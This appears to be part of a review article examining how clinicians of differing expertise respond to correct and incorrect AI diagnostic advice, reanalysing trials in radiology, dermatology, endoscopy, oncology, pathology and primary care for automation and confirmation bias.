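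### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly find the same advantage for experience, but they differ on whether it has a drawback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback reduced radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, which the paper suggests may have anchored them to their first decision. If so, part of their protection came from a reluctance to change their minds, which would also lead them to reject correct advice.

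*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) found no such drawback. Primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed middle ear infections with an invented AI that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (false conflict errors) and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right (true conflict errors). Since the more experienced physicians made fewer errors of both kinds, they seem to have judged the advice better, like the radiologists who read chest X-rays, rather than just ignored more of it.

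The preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence. It tested software that underlines descriptions of autism-related behaviour in a child's records, counts how many diagnostic criteria they meet and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. With the software, they were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong.

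The effect of a wrong suggestion depended on whether participants had completed their medical training (p = .031 for the interaction). When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right in 68.75% of decisions and trained clinicians in 56.25%. When it was wrong, trainees were right in none and trained clinicians in 66.67%. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but makes clinicians rely too much on their own view when the software is right.

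The data are too thin for that conclusion. Participants made only ten decisions in which the software's suggestion was wrong, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so a single correct answer from a trainee would have raised the trainees' score from 0% to 25%. The ten decisions concerned only two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's records stating that the child had autism, which was the correct answer and contradicted the software.

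Completed training was also a doubtful measure of expertise in this study. Without the software, trained clinicians were right 68% of the time and trainees 65%. The trained clinicians were much more confident, however. If the difference in how the two groups responded to wrong suggestions is real, it may reflect confidence in their own judgement more than knowledge of autism.

Few trials of wrong advice from language models have yet compared levels of experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag et al., 2026) tested ten radiology residents in their first three years of training and ten in their fourth or fifth year. All twenty had completed a rotation in breast imaging. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated 15 fictional patients, each with a written description of breast scans and an estimated risk of cancer, and two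 radiologists checked every case. Each case had one version with a suitable estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

| Residents' management decisions that were correct | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early residents, malignant cases only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
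| Advanced residents, malignant cases only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. Among early residents, the share of correct decisions for patients with cancer fell by almost half. Advanced residents were also better at noticing when an estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was suitable and 1 when it was wrong. For early residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

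This result supports expertise more strongly than those from chest X-rays and mammograms, and the study's design probably explains some of the difference. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read a written description of the scan, so they did not have to find the abnormality themselves. Anyone who knew what the description meant could see that a low risk of cancer did not fit it. Half of the estimates were wrong, which may also have put the more knowledgeable residents on guard. The early residents also had trouble with the task itself, putting only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group even with a suitable estimate.

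Even when the residents had classified a scan correctly despite the AI's wrong estimate, they acted on that estimate 19.4% of the time by following the AI's suggestion about what to do next. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents used the estimate for reassurance when deciding how to act.

The advice in this trial was a percentage with a short interpretation, which is quite unlike a conversation with a current chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but neither the studies it covers nor the residents' trial tested this directly. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting help from a language model. The benefit did not differ significantly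 with seniority (P = .10), but the researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They included no junior physicians and did not design the study to test wrong advice.

### Fewer errors or better resistance

If a study doesn't record people's judgements before they see the advice, it can't distinguish false conflict errors from false confirmation errors. Expertise can then appear to change how people respond to advice when it does not.

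The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment may have accepted less wrong advice only because they make fewer mistakes on their own. Suppose that, without advice, radiologists would have made the suggested wrong diagnosis in 10 cases out of 100, and the other physicians in 32. Suppose also that everyone keeps a diagnosis that the advice confirms, and that both groups accept 44% of the wrong advice that contradicts their own diagnosis. The radiologists then accept 10 + 40 = 50 wrong diagnoses, and the other physicians accept 32 + 30 = 62, which matches the acceptance rates in the experiment. Other assumptions fit the results equally well, including some in which radiologists are much better at resisting contradicting advice.

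*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating these explanations. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

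Without the software, the least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of these features, the middle group in 18 and the most experienced group in 19. When the software marked the feature, the number fell to 7 in the least experienced group and 14 in the middle group, but stayed at 19 in the most experienced group. Since the groups had judged the features about equally well without the software, fewer initial mistakes cannot explain why the most experienced group did better with it. Most of the ratings that rose with the software had been confident "no aneurysm" ratings without it, so the advice had contradicted the reader. This is good evidence that experience helps people resist advice that contradicts their judgment, although each group had only three members.

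The inexperienced radiologists also had the most to gain from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its help, while the other two groups found nearly all of them alone. Radiologists could also accept the software's finding without believing it. Two said that they would feel compelled by the possible legal consequences to follow up anything it marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm.

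The recommendations for further tests give a rough idea of what happened when the wrong advice matched what the radiologists already believed. Reading alone, the most experienced radiologists recommended a follow-up scan or an examination of the arteries for 11 of the 30 harmless features. With the software, which had marked all 30 as aneurysms, they did so for 9. These totals do not show whether the 9 were among the original 11, and following up a doubtful artery can be sensible. Still, although the software did not lead these radiologists to raise new false alarms, they kept recommending tests about as often as before.

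## Specialists and non-specialists given the same advice

Three studies, on melanoma, lung cancer and a precancerous condition of the oesophagus, recorded physicians' judgements before and after they saw an AI's advice. In the melanoma and oesophagus studies, both the more skilled and the less skilled physicians kept nearly every wrong answer that the AI also gave.

### The melanoma counts

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians judged the same magnified photographs of moles and melanomas three times, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and outlined where the AI had found them. The AI diagnosed a melanoma whenever it detected at least two such warning signs. The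 clinicians' average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well.

Wies and colleagues compared the first and third readings of 109 of these clinicians, 1,508 pairs of judgements in all. Their "best" group is the 15 clinicians who matched the AI's accuracy when working alone, and their "worst" group is 20 clinicians from the bottom quarter. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

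| | All 109 | Best 15 | Worst 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 509 of 1,508 (34%) | 26 of 205 (13%) | 145 of 272 (53%) |
| Final answer wrong | 413 of 1,508 (27%) | 38 of 205 (19%) | 99 of 272 (36%) |
| Kept a wrong answer that the AI shared (false confirmation error) | 131 of 150 (87%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| Rejected correct advice that contradicted them (true conflict error) | 160 of 359 (45%) | 6 of 13 (46%) | 52 of 104 (50%) |
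| Gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (false conflict error) | 64 of 146 (44%) | 12 of 26 (46%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Gave up a correct answer that the AI shared (true confirmation error) | 58 of 853 (7%) | 8 of 153 (5%) | 4 of 103 (4%) |

When the AI gave the same wrong answer they had, the best clinicians kept that answer about as often as the worst. The 74 clinicians in between kept it in 82 of 96 cases (85%). But the best clinicians shared a mistake with the AI less often, in 6% of their judgements compared with 15% for the worst.

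The two groups also behaved alike across all the answers the AI agreed with, right or wrong. The best clinicians left 95% of these answers unchanged and the worst left 94%, even though the worst had more reason to reconsider. They were wrong in 28% of these cases, compared with 8% for the best clinicians.

When the AI was wrong, the best clinicians ended up agreeing with it in 24 of 39 cases (62%) and the worst in 43 of 65 (66%). The worst clinicians had already made 37 of their 43 mistakes on their own, while the best clinicians had given up a correct answer in half of their 24. A study that recorded only final answers would have missed this difference, and the two groups would have seemed almost equally easy to mislead.

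Clinicians' accuracy also made little difference to how often they gave way when the AI contradicted them. The best clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 19 of 39 disagreements (49%) and the worst in 58 of 128 (45%). The best had been right in 26 of their 39 disagreements, so they should have kept most of their answers. The worst should have switched far more often than they did, because the AI had been right in 104 of their 128 disagreements.

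In the comment that prompted this reanalysis, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler claimed that AI support nearly eliminated true conflict errors among the weakest clinicians. Wies and colleagues rejected the claim because those clinicians still refused correct advice in 52 of 104 cases. Among all clinicians, they did find slightly fewer true conflict errors with the explained diagnosis (160) than with the diagnosis alone (170). They credited the explanations for the difference, though the clinicians were also seeing the images for a third time.

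The worst clinicians made false conflict errors, giving up a correct answer for a wrong one, in a quarter of the cases where that could happen, compared with nearly half for the best. The mammography and aneurysm studies found the reverse for experienced radiologists. But with only 24 and 26 cases, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the groups were equally resistant to these errors.

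### The mistakes that good clinicians share with the AI

Wies and colleagues describe the clinicians' correctness and the AI's as independent, because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. The AI therefore could not have influenced that diagnosis, but the errors were still not statistically independent, because some photographs were hard for both. The AI was wrong on 15% of the images that clinicians had read correctly and on 29% of those they had misread.

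The AI's mistakes overlapped most with those of the best clinicians. It repeated 13 of their 26 mistakes (50%), compared with 41 of the worst clinicians' 145 (28%). A likely reason is that weak clinicians misread many ordinary images that the AI gets right, while strong clinicians mostly fail on unusual ones that are also difficult for the AI. If so, greater skill reduces a person's mistakes, but an AI will contradict a smaller share of those that remain. The evidence is only 26 mistakes by 15 people, and several may involve the same few images.

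Because their errors overlapped, agreement between the best clinicians and the AI was also weaker evidence that an answer was right. If their errors had been independent, the answers they agreed on would have been right about 97% of the time, but only 92% were. Any of these clinicians who took the AI's support at face value would have expected about 5 errors among the 166 answers they agreed on, but there were 13.

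### How much of the difference is luck

The best clinicians made 38 errors with the AI and 26 without it. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler concluded that AI support makes the best clinicians less accurate. Wies and colleagues confirmed the figures, but they do not show that bad advice caused the extra errors.

The breakdown by type of case gives one reason for doubt. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the best clinicians gave up 12 correct answers and corrected 7 wrong ones, a net loss of 5. When it agreed, they gave up 8 correct answers and corrected 1 wrong one, a net loss of 7. So more than half of the overall decline came from cases where the AI agreed with them. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings may explain much of the loss in those cases.

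The 109 clinicians changed 77 of the 1,003 answers that the AI agreed with, or about 8%. Such changes hurt accurate people most, because nearly all their initial answers are correct. If the best clinicians had changed 8% of their answers at random, about 14 correct answers would have become wrong and 2 wrong answers would have become correct, raising their errors from 26 to 38. The exact match with the actual rise is a coincidence, since these clinicians changed their answers far more often when the AI disagreed with them than when it agreed. Still, ordinary inconsistency could produce a rise of 12 errors.

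Inconsistency cannot explain why the worst clinicians improved. They went from 145 errors to 99, while random changes at the same rate would have left them with about 144. The whole net gain came from cases where the AI contradicted them, in which they corrected 52 mistakes and gave up only 6 correct answers.

A second problem is that the way the groups were formed may have sorted clinicians by luck as well as skill. Each clinician read only about 14 images, so reaching the AI's accuracy of 80.4% meant getting at least 12 right. If all 109 clinicians had been equally skilled, with a 66% chance of being right on every image, around ten of them would have reached that score by luck, and only 15 actually did. The worst group was right 47% of the time on a two-way choice, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, which also suggests bad luck as well as low skill.

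This also weakens the comparison of false confirmation rates. If the two groups differed much less in skill than in score, they would have kept the mistakes they shared with the AI at similar rates even if skill offers protection. The best clinicians' rate is also based on only 13 cases, so one more correction would have lowered it from 92% to 85%. The melanoma data therefore give no sign that skilled clinicians check confirming advice more effectively, but a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

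### Trust and attention

Clinicians in the melanoma study also rated their trust in each of the AI's diagnoses from 1 to 10. Their average rating was 7.55 when their own diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.80 when it did not. Chanda and colleagues collected these ratings while the AI's diagnosis was visible, so clinicians may have trusted the AI because it agreed with them, or they may have agreed with it because they trusted it.

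Their analysis of the explanations avoids part of this problem, because clinicians had marked the features supporting their own diagnosis in the first reading, before any AI support. When clinician and AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the AI more the more its reasons overlapped with theirs (a correlation of 0.23, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When both diagnosed a harmless mole, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.1. Chanda and colleagues suspect the training data caused this. For most moles, one of the dermatologists who labelled the images had chosen "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma. The AI learned to give that reason often, and many participants did not accept it.

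Adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Clinicians agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.126). Clinicians who reported more experience with the dermatoscope gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (correlation 0.2, p = 0.03). Those who rarely used it were the most accurate with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. Familiarity with the features may help a clinician notice when an explanation does not fit the image, but the correlation is weak and leaves most of the variation in how explanations affected clinicians' accuracy unexplained.

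A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Their gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex. Dermatologists thus seem to look less at images when the AI agrees with them. Some of that difference may be due to lesion complexity, because complex lesions probably cause more disagreements. In this study, explanations did raise accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points over the AI's diagnosis alone.

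### Barrett's oesophagus

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, tested 22 endoscopists, physicians who examine the digestive tract with a camera. The study grouped them by experience, so luck on the test did not affect who counted as an expert. The endoscopists looked for early cancer and its precursors in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn cancerous. They judged half the videos first without AI and then with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas, and the other half in the opposite order. Tissue samples had established the correct answers.

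The table below is calculated from the published counts of 1,034 pairs of judgements. The AI was right in 85% of them.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 201 of 282 (71%) | 509 of 752 (68%) |
| Final answer correct | 208 of 282 (74%) | 562 of 752 (75%) |
| Kept a wrong answer that the AI shared | 23 of 24 (96%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Rejected correct advice that contradicted them | 41 of 57 (72%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |
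| Gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Gave up a correct answer that the AI shared | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |

(Roser and colleagues describe 4 experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts fit 6 and 16. Four people judging 48 videos each could not have produced 282 pairs.)

Experts again kept almost every mistake that the AI shared, as did non-experts. With the melanoma cases included, the stronger groups kept 35 of 37 shared mistakes and the weaker groups 93 of 101. Because 37 mistakes is a small sample, the stronger groups' underlying rate could plausibly be as low as about 82%. Neither study had a group that looked again without advice, so people may have kept some of these mistakes even without the AI.

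The pattern of shared errors also appears here, in a weaker form. The AI was wrong on 10% of the videos that examiners had judged correctly alone and on 26% of those they had misjudged. It was wrong on 30% of the videos that experts had misjudged and 25% of those that non-experts had misjudged. This five-point gap is much smaller than the one between the best and worst clinicians in the melanoma data.

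Roser and colleagues instead emphasise that examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 16% of all decisions. Of these 165 decisions, 154 were true conflict errors. Such errors occurred in 64% of the cases where they were possible, compared with 45% in the melanoma study.

They attribute the problem partly to experts' reluctance to trust an algorithm, based on two comparisons. When the AI was correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct answer to a wrong one (p = 0.042), and non-experts were more likely to change a wrong answer to a correct one (also p = 0.042). These findings appear to be a single test described from both sides, because every change was either for the worse or for the better. With correct advice, experts changed 21 answers, 5 of them for the worse, and non-experts changed 76, 6 of them for the worse. A standard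 chi-squared test on those four numbers gives the same p-value of 0.042.

That test's result is fragile. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.056 for the same numbers. Those numbers also leave out every case in which an examiner changed nothing, and those cases include most of the disregarded advice. In the fuller comparison in the table, experts rejected 72% of the correct advice that contradicted them and non-experts rejected 62%. That difference is in the same direction and could also be due to chance (p about 0.16).

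Confidence may explain why experts resisted the AI's advice more. They reported more confidence than non-experts both without the AI and with it, whether or not it was right. Yet their first answers were only about three percentage points more accurate. This small gap is less surprising given that experts averaged 15 years of practice and 71 Barrett's cases a year, while non-experts averaged 10 years and about 60 cases. In interviews, examiners often could give no specific reason for overruling the AI beyond a sense that its output "did not feel right".

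The AI raised the non-experts' accuracy by 7 percentage points and the experts' by 2.5, enough for the non-experts to catch up. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust would have led to correct assessments in about 16% more cases. That overstates the gain, because examiners were right in 55 cases where the AI was wrong, and they would have got those wrong by following it. The net improvement would have been about 11 percentage points.

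The timing of the second look probably made examiners less willing to change their answers than the melanoma clinicians were. Roser and colleagues left no waiting period between the two rounds, whereas the melanoma readings were at least two weeks apart. Examiners changed 2% of the answers the AI agreed with, compared with 8% in the melanoma study, and gave way in 34% of disagreements, compared with 52%. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the gap between the studies does not measure the effect of timing alone.

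When experts gave up a correct answer, their average confidence rose from 3.1 to 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, while that of non-experts rose from 2.65 to 3.1. There were only ten such cases among the experts and neither rise was statistically significant, but the low starting values suggest that examiners mostly changed their answers when they were already unsure. The AI's highlighting also often flickered on and off in these cases. Only 37.5% of the changes to a wrong answer followed a stable signal, compared with 82.2% of the changes to a correct one.

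### Predicting who will respond to lung cancer treatment

In the lung cancer study, Prelaj and colleagues gave ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians, a mix of residents and general oncologists, the records of patients about to start immunotherapy. Each physician predicted for each of ten patients whether the treatment would at least halt the disease, then predicted again with an AI model's output and a chart of the factors behind it. These were forecasts, so physicians could not settle them by studying the records more closely. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each of the 100 patients, for a total of 200 assessments.

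Physicians adopted correct suggestions 74.5% of the time. Specialists followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones and non-specialists 63.6%, so specialists appear to have been easier to mislead in this study. The difference could easily be due to chance. Each group made 100 assessments, and even if all of them had involved incorrect suggestions, the gap would give a p-value of about 0.19.

The real numbers must be smaller, because the AI was not wrong about every patient. Both groups assessed the same patients and presumably saw the same wrong suggestions, but no single number of cases up to 100 gives both 72.2% and 63.6%. The percentages therefore probably cover only the wrong suggestions that contradicted a physician's first prediction, which would differ in number between the groups. The smallest fractions that fit are 13 of 18 for specialists and 7 of 11 for non-specialists. If so, these are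 false conflict errors, and they are not evidence of how specialists treat wrong advice that agrees with them.

The specialists also probably knew no more about this question than the non-specialists. Prelaj and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' predictions, with or without the AI. Physicians as a whole were right 57% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 65% of the time afterward. The treatment halted the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who predicted success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. With the AI's help, physicians identified more of the patients who would benefit (87%, up from 72%) but slightly fewer of those who would not. If specialists' training does not improve their forecasts, they have no better basis than non-specialists for spotting a bad suggestion.

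The specialist and the non-specialist assigned to the same patient agreed much more often once both had seen the AI's output. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.11 to 0.48. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the two disagreed about some 36 patients in 100 beforehand and about 15 afterwards. Both were wrong about roughly a quarter of patients before and after seeing the output. The AI helped the pair agree on more correct predictions, but it also removed over half of the disagreements that might have prompted someone to take another look.

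## Pathologists and hospital staff whose first judgement was confirmed

In the melanoma and oesophagus studies, a physician's answer either matched the AI's or did not. But many medical judgements are numbers, so advice can be close to a person's own answer without matching it. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used a numerical task in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* to test whether pathologists give an AI's estimate more weight when it is close to their own mistaken one.

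### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Participants looked at images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic tests, which need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If they overestimate the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and get a false negative. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

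Twenty-eight people finished the experiment: 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience. Each person estimated the percentage alone for 20 images, then did the same images again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone, though participants could still answer late. After each estimate, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

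The AI was a real program that found and classified cells. It was very accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest, partly because those images differed from the breast cancer images Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on. Participants could also see which cells it had counted as tumour, and a typical example of a tumour cell and of a normal one.

To measure how much people relied on the AI, Rosbach and colleagues took the distance between the first and final estimates and divided it by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's:

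advice weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has an advice weight of 0.5. If she settles on 35%, the weight is 0.25. The scale runs from 0 to 1, like the weight of advice in the slider experiments.

They also used regression to estimate how strongly the final estimate depended on each of the two earlier numbers. The coefficients are weights too, but they describe a whole group of cases and need not add up to 1. The table compares cases where the AI was within 15 percentage points of the first estimate with those where it was further away. In all these cases, both the first and the final estimate were wrong by more than five points.

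| | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Regression weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Regression weight of the person's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average advice weight | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The AI's estimate seemed to count for more than twice as much as the pathologist's own when the two were close, but they counted about equally when they were far apart. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the AI had triggered confirmation bias.

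### Does closeness explain the weights?

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. When two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which one a person followed. If the AI's estimate is 10 points from the pathologist's, swapping the weights of 0.60 and 0.25 would change the predicted final answer by only 3.5 points. That is less than the five-point margin of error Rosbach and colleagues allowed for a correct answer.

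The regression weights for the close cases are therefore imprecise. The AI's true weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.93, and the weight of the first estimate was not clearly different from zero (p = 0.09). Rosbach and colleagues report no test of whether the weights differed between close and distant advice. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives p-values of about 0.35 for the difference in the AI's weight and 0.16 for the difference in the first estimate's weight, so chance could explain both.

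Ordinary inconsistency also makes close advice look more influential than it is. A pathologist might ignore the AI and still give a second estimate 10 points above or below her first estimate of 30%. If the AI's estimate was 34%, her advice weight is 0.63 if her estimate rose and 0.42 if it fell. If the AI's estimate was 70%, the weights are 0.25 and 0.17. The average of 0.55 for close advice is therefore barely above what inconsistency alone could produce.

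The selection of cases is also a problem. Rosbach and colleagues wanted to study false confirmation, so they kept only close cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. For example, if the true figure is 40%, a pathologist might first say 55%, see the AI's estimate of 60%, then look again and answer 42%. She has caught a mistake that the AI shared, but the analysis leaves her out because her final answer was right. Without such cases, nobody can calculate how often pathologists kept a shared mistake instead of correcting it. The 78 cases make up 14% of the 560 assisted estimates, but that percentage is not a false confirmation rate.

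Requiring the final estimate and the AI's estimate to err in the same direction also makes them more alike, regardless of what the pathologist was thinking. Rosbach and colleagues did not apply this rule to the distant cases. In some of those, the AI's estimate was correct and the pathologist did not adopt it. The two columns of the table therefore differ in more than the distance of the advice.

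An earlier step in the analysis has a similar weakness. Across 216 estimates that ended wrong, the gap between the final estimate and the AI's grew by 0.61 points for every point between the first estimate and the AI's. (The formula as printed would give a negative number, so one of the differences was probably subtracted in reverse.) But anyone who gave the AI a constant weight of 0.39 would produce this result, because 61% of the original gap would always remain. Rosbach and colleagues recognise this, so they added the comparison of weights. They also found a similar slope, 0.52, among estimates that ended right, so the pattern is not specific to shared mistakes.

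The difference in confidence is harder to dismiss. Pathologists who were wrong were 0.63 points more confident on a five-point scale when the AI was close to their first estimate. Some increase is reasonable, since independent agreement is evidence of being right. The pathologists may also have been more confident about these images from the start. Rosbach and colleagues collected confidence ratings in the unaided round, but their reported comparison uses only the ratings given with the AI, so it does not show how much the AI's agreement raised confidence.

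### The effect of the timer

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because hurried people tend to rely on what they already believe. The average advice weight rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005), while confidence hardly changed. The slope relating the AI's distance from the first estimate to the AI's distance from the final estimate fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They interpret this as a shift from confirmation bias to automation bias, in which hurried pathologists followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

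The higher advice weight is reasonably good evidence that people relied more on the AI when rushed. The lower slope adds little, because it would have fallen even if people gave advice the same weight however close it was to their own judgement. Raising the AI's weight from 35% to 44% reduces the remaining gap between the person's judgement and the AI's from 65% of its original size to 56%. The lower slope therefore cannot show that time pressure protects anyone from accepting a mistake because the AI shares it.

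### No novices to compare with

The experiment provides little evidence about whether expertise changes the effect. Nearly all the participants were qualified pathologists, and Rosbach and colleagues do not compare those with long and short careers. At most, the results show that experienced specialists are prone to accept AI advice that confirms their first judgement. Beginners might be more prone to this, less prone, or no different.

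*Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, a bachelor's thesis in economics by Victor Rosenbacke (2026), did compare dermatologists by skill. It divided them into four groups by performance and found that no group reliably caught mistakes that the AI shared. But its 4,905 decisions match the number that 109 clinicians would make by reading 15 images three times each. They probably come from the melanoma study, so the thesis can't be counted as independent support for that study's false confirmation rates.

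### Children with ear infections

In Rikard Rosenbacke's ear-infection study, physicians gave yes-or-no answers, which makes it easier to see when they changed their minds. Before diagnosing any of the children, the eleven physicians ranked seven risk factors, such as earlier infections, family history and siblings. Rosenbacke hoped that ranking the factors and committing to a diagnosis would make them think about the AI's advice instead of copying it. He also told them to assume that the algorithm met national guidelines.

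The explanation was a chart of how much each factor affected the algorithm's output on average, so it did not give separate reasons for each child. The counts below, calculated from Rosenbacke's results, show how often physicians changed their answer at each step.

| | After seeing the AI's answer | After seeing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI disagreed with their current answer | 15 of 51 changed (29%) | 13 of 36 changed (36%) |
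| AI agreed with their current answer | 0 of 59 changed | 2 of 74 changed (3%) |

Physicians often reconsidered when the AI disagreed with them but almost never when it agreed. They switched about as often when the AI was wrong to contradict them (6 of 20 cases) as when it was right to (9 of 31).

One physician made both of the changes in the bottom row. "The first time, I ranked things wrong in my mind," the physician said after seeing the chart. One change corrected a mistake that the AI had also made, but the other replaced a correct answer that the AI had supported. Being willing to question answers the AI agreed with did not improve this physician's accuracy, because the physician had no reliable way to tell which of those answers were wrong.

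Rosenbacke attributes about two thirds of all errors to false confirmation. The physicians finished with 47 wrong diagnoses out of 110, and in 29 of these (62%) they agreed with the AI's wrong answer both before and after the explanation. However, 6 of those 29 were false conflict errors, in which the physicians had diagnosed correctly at first and switched when they saw the AI's answer. Only 23 of the 47 errors (49%) were ones the physicians had made on their own before seeing the AI give the same wrong answer. The physicians and the AI initially shared 24 mistakes, and nine of these concerned a single child.

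The physicians had plenty of medical training, and nine were consultants, though from a range of specialties. But they were given only the seven risk factors, and their first diagnoses on this yes-or-no question were right just half the time. Seven of the ten children had recurrent infections, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate. The physicians' training gave them little advantage on this task, so the study is a poor test of domain expertise.

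We also learn little from comparing the physicians with each other. The four who did best alone went from 65% correct to 68% by the end, and the other seven went from 41% to 51%. Each physician assessed ten children, so luck alone could have put a physician in either group. Ten of the eleven never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, so there is almost no variation for skill to explain.

In their paper on second opinions, Rosenbacke and colleagues used simulations to argue that false confirmation errors are probably pervasive in clinical practice. They recommend that physicians decide before consulting the AI, and that the software remind them that both they and the AI may be wrong. The ear-infection study suggests that deciding first is not enough. Its physicians ranked the risk factors and made a decision before consulting the AI, yet they kept nearly every mistake they shared with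 it. The study did not test reminders.

### Admitting patients with COVID-19

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, measured what people decided and how long they took. Their 23 participants included consultants, junior doctors, nurses and a pharmacist. They read ten invented cases of patients with cancer and COVID-19 and decided whether to admit each patient to hospital or send them home. A tool called CORONET gave a recommendation and a severity score for every patient. For the last five, it also gave an explanation: a chart that placed the patient among earlier ones, and bars for the test results and other features that had raised or lowered the score.

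| Median time per decision | Participant followed the tool | Participant went against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| With explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance when the tool gave explanations (p < 0.001), but could have been due to chance when it didn't (p = 0.097). Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations increased confirmation bias by making participants surer of decisions the tool supported. They also suggest that explanations had a benefit, since participants seem to have thought for longer before overruling the tool when it gave them.

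The study did not record what participants thought before they saw the recommendation, so quick agreement could reflect confirmation bias, automation bias or just an easy case. The cases with explanations always came second, when participants had had practice or may have been losing interest. Nine of the 23 participants finished the questionnaire in less than 15 minutes, though it should have taken about half an hour.

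For two patients, the tool wrongly recommended discharge because it assessed only the severity of COVID-19 and not complications of cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation that came without an explanation, and 11 followed the one that came with an explanation. The two recommendations were for different patients, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the explanation. The 12 decisions to overrule the tool for the patient whose recommendation was explained were probably about half of all decisions against it in the explained set, so the median of 84 seconds may partly reflect how long people needed for her case.

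Wysocki and colleagues found one link with expertise. Participants who rated their own knowledge of such patients lower found the tool more helpful, even without an explanation (correlation −0.48, p = 0.02). This correlation is between perceived expertise and opinions of the tool, so it does not show who checked the tool's recommendations more carefully.

### What explanations add to agreement

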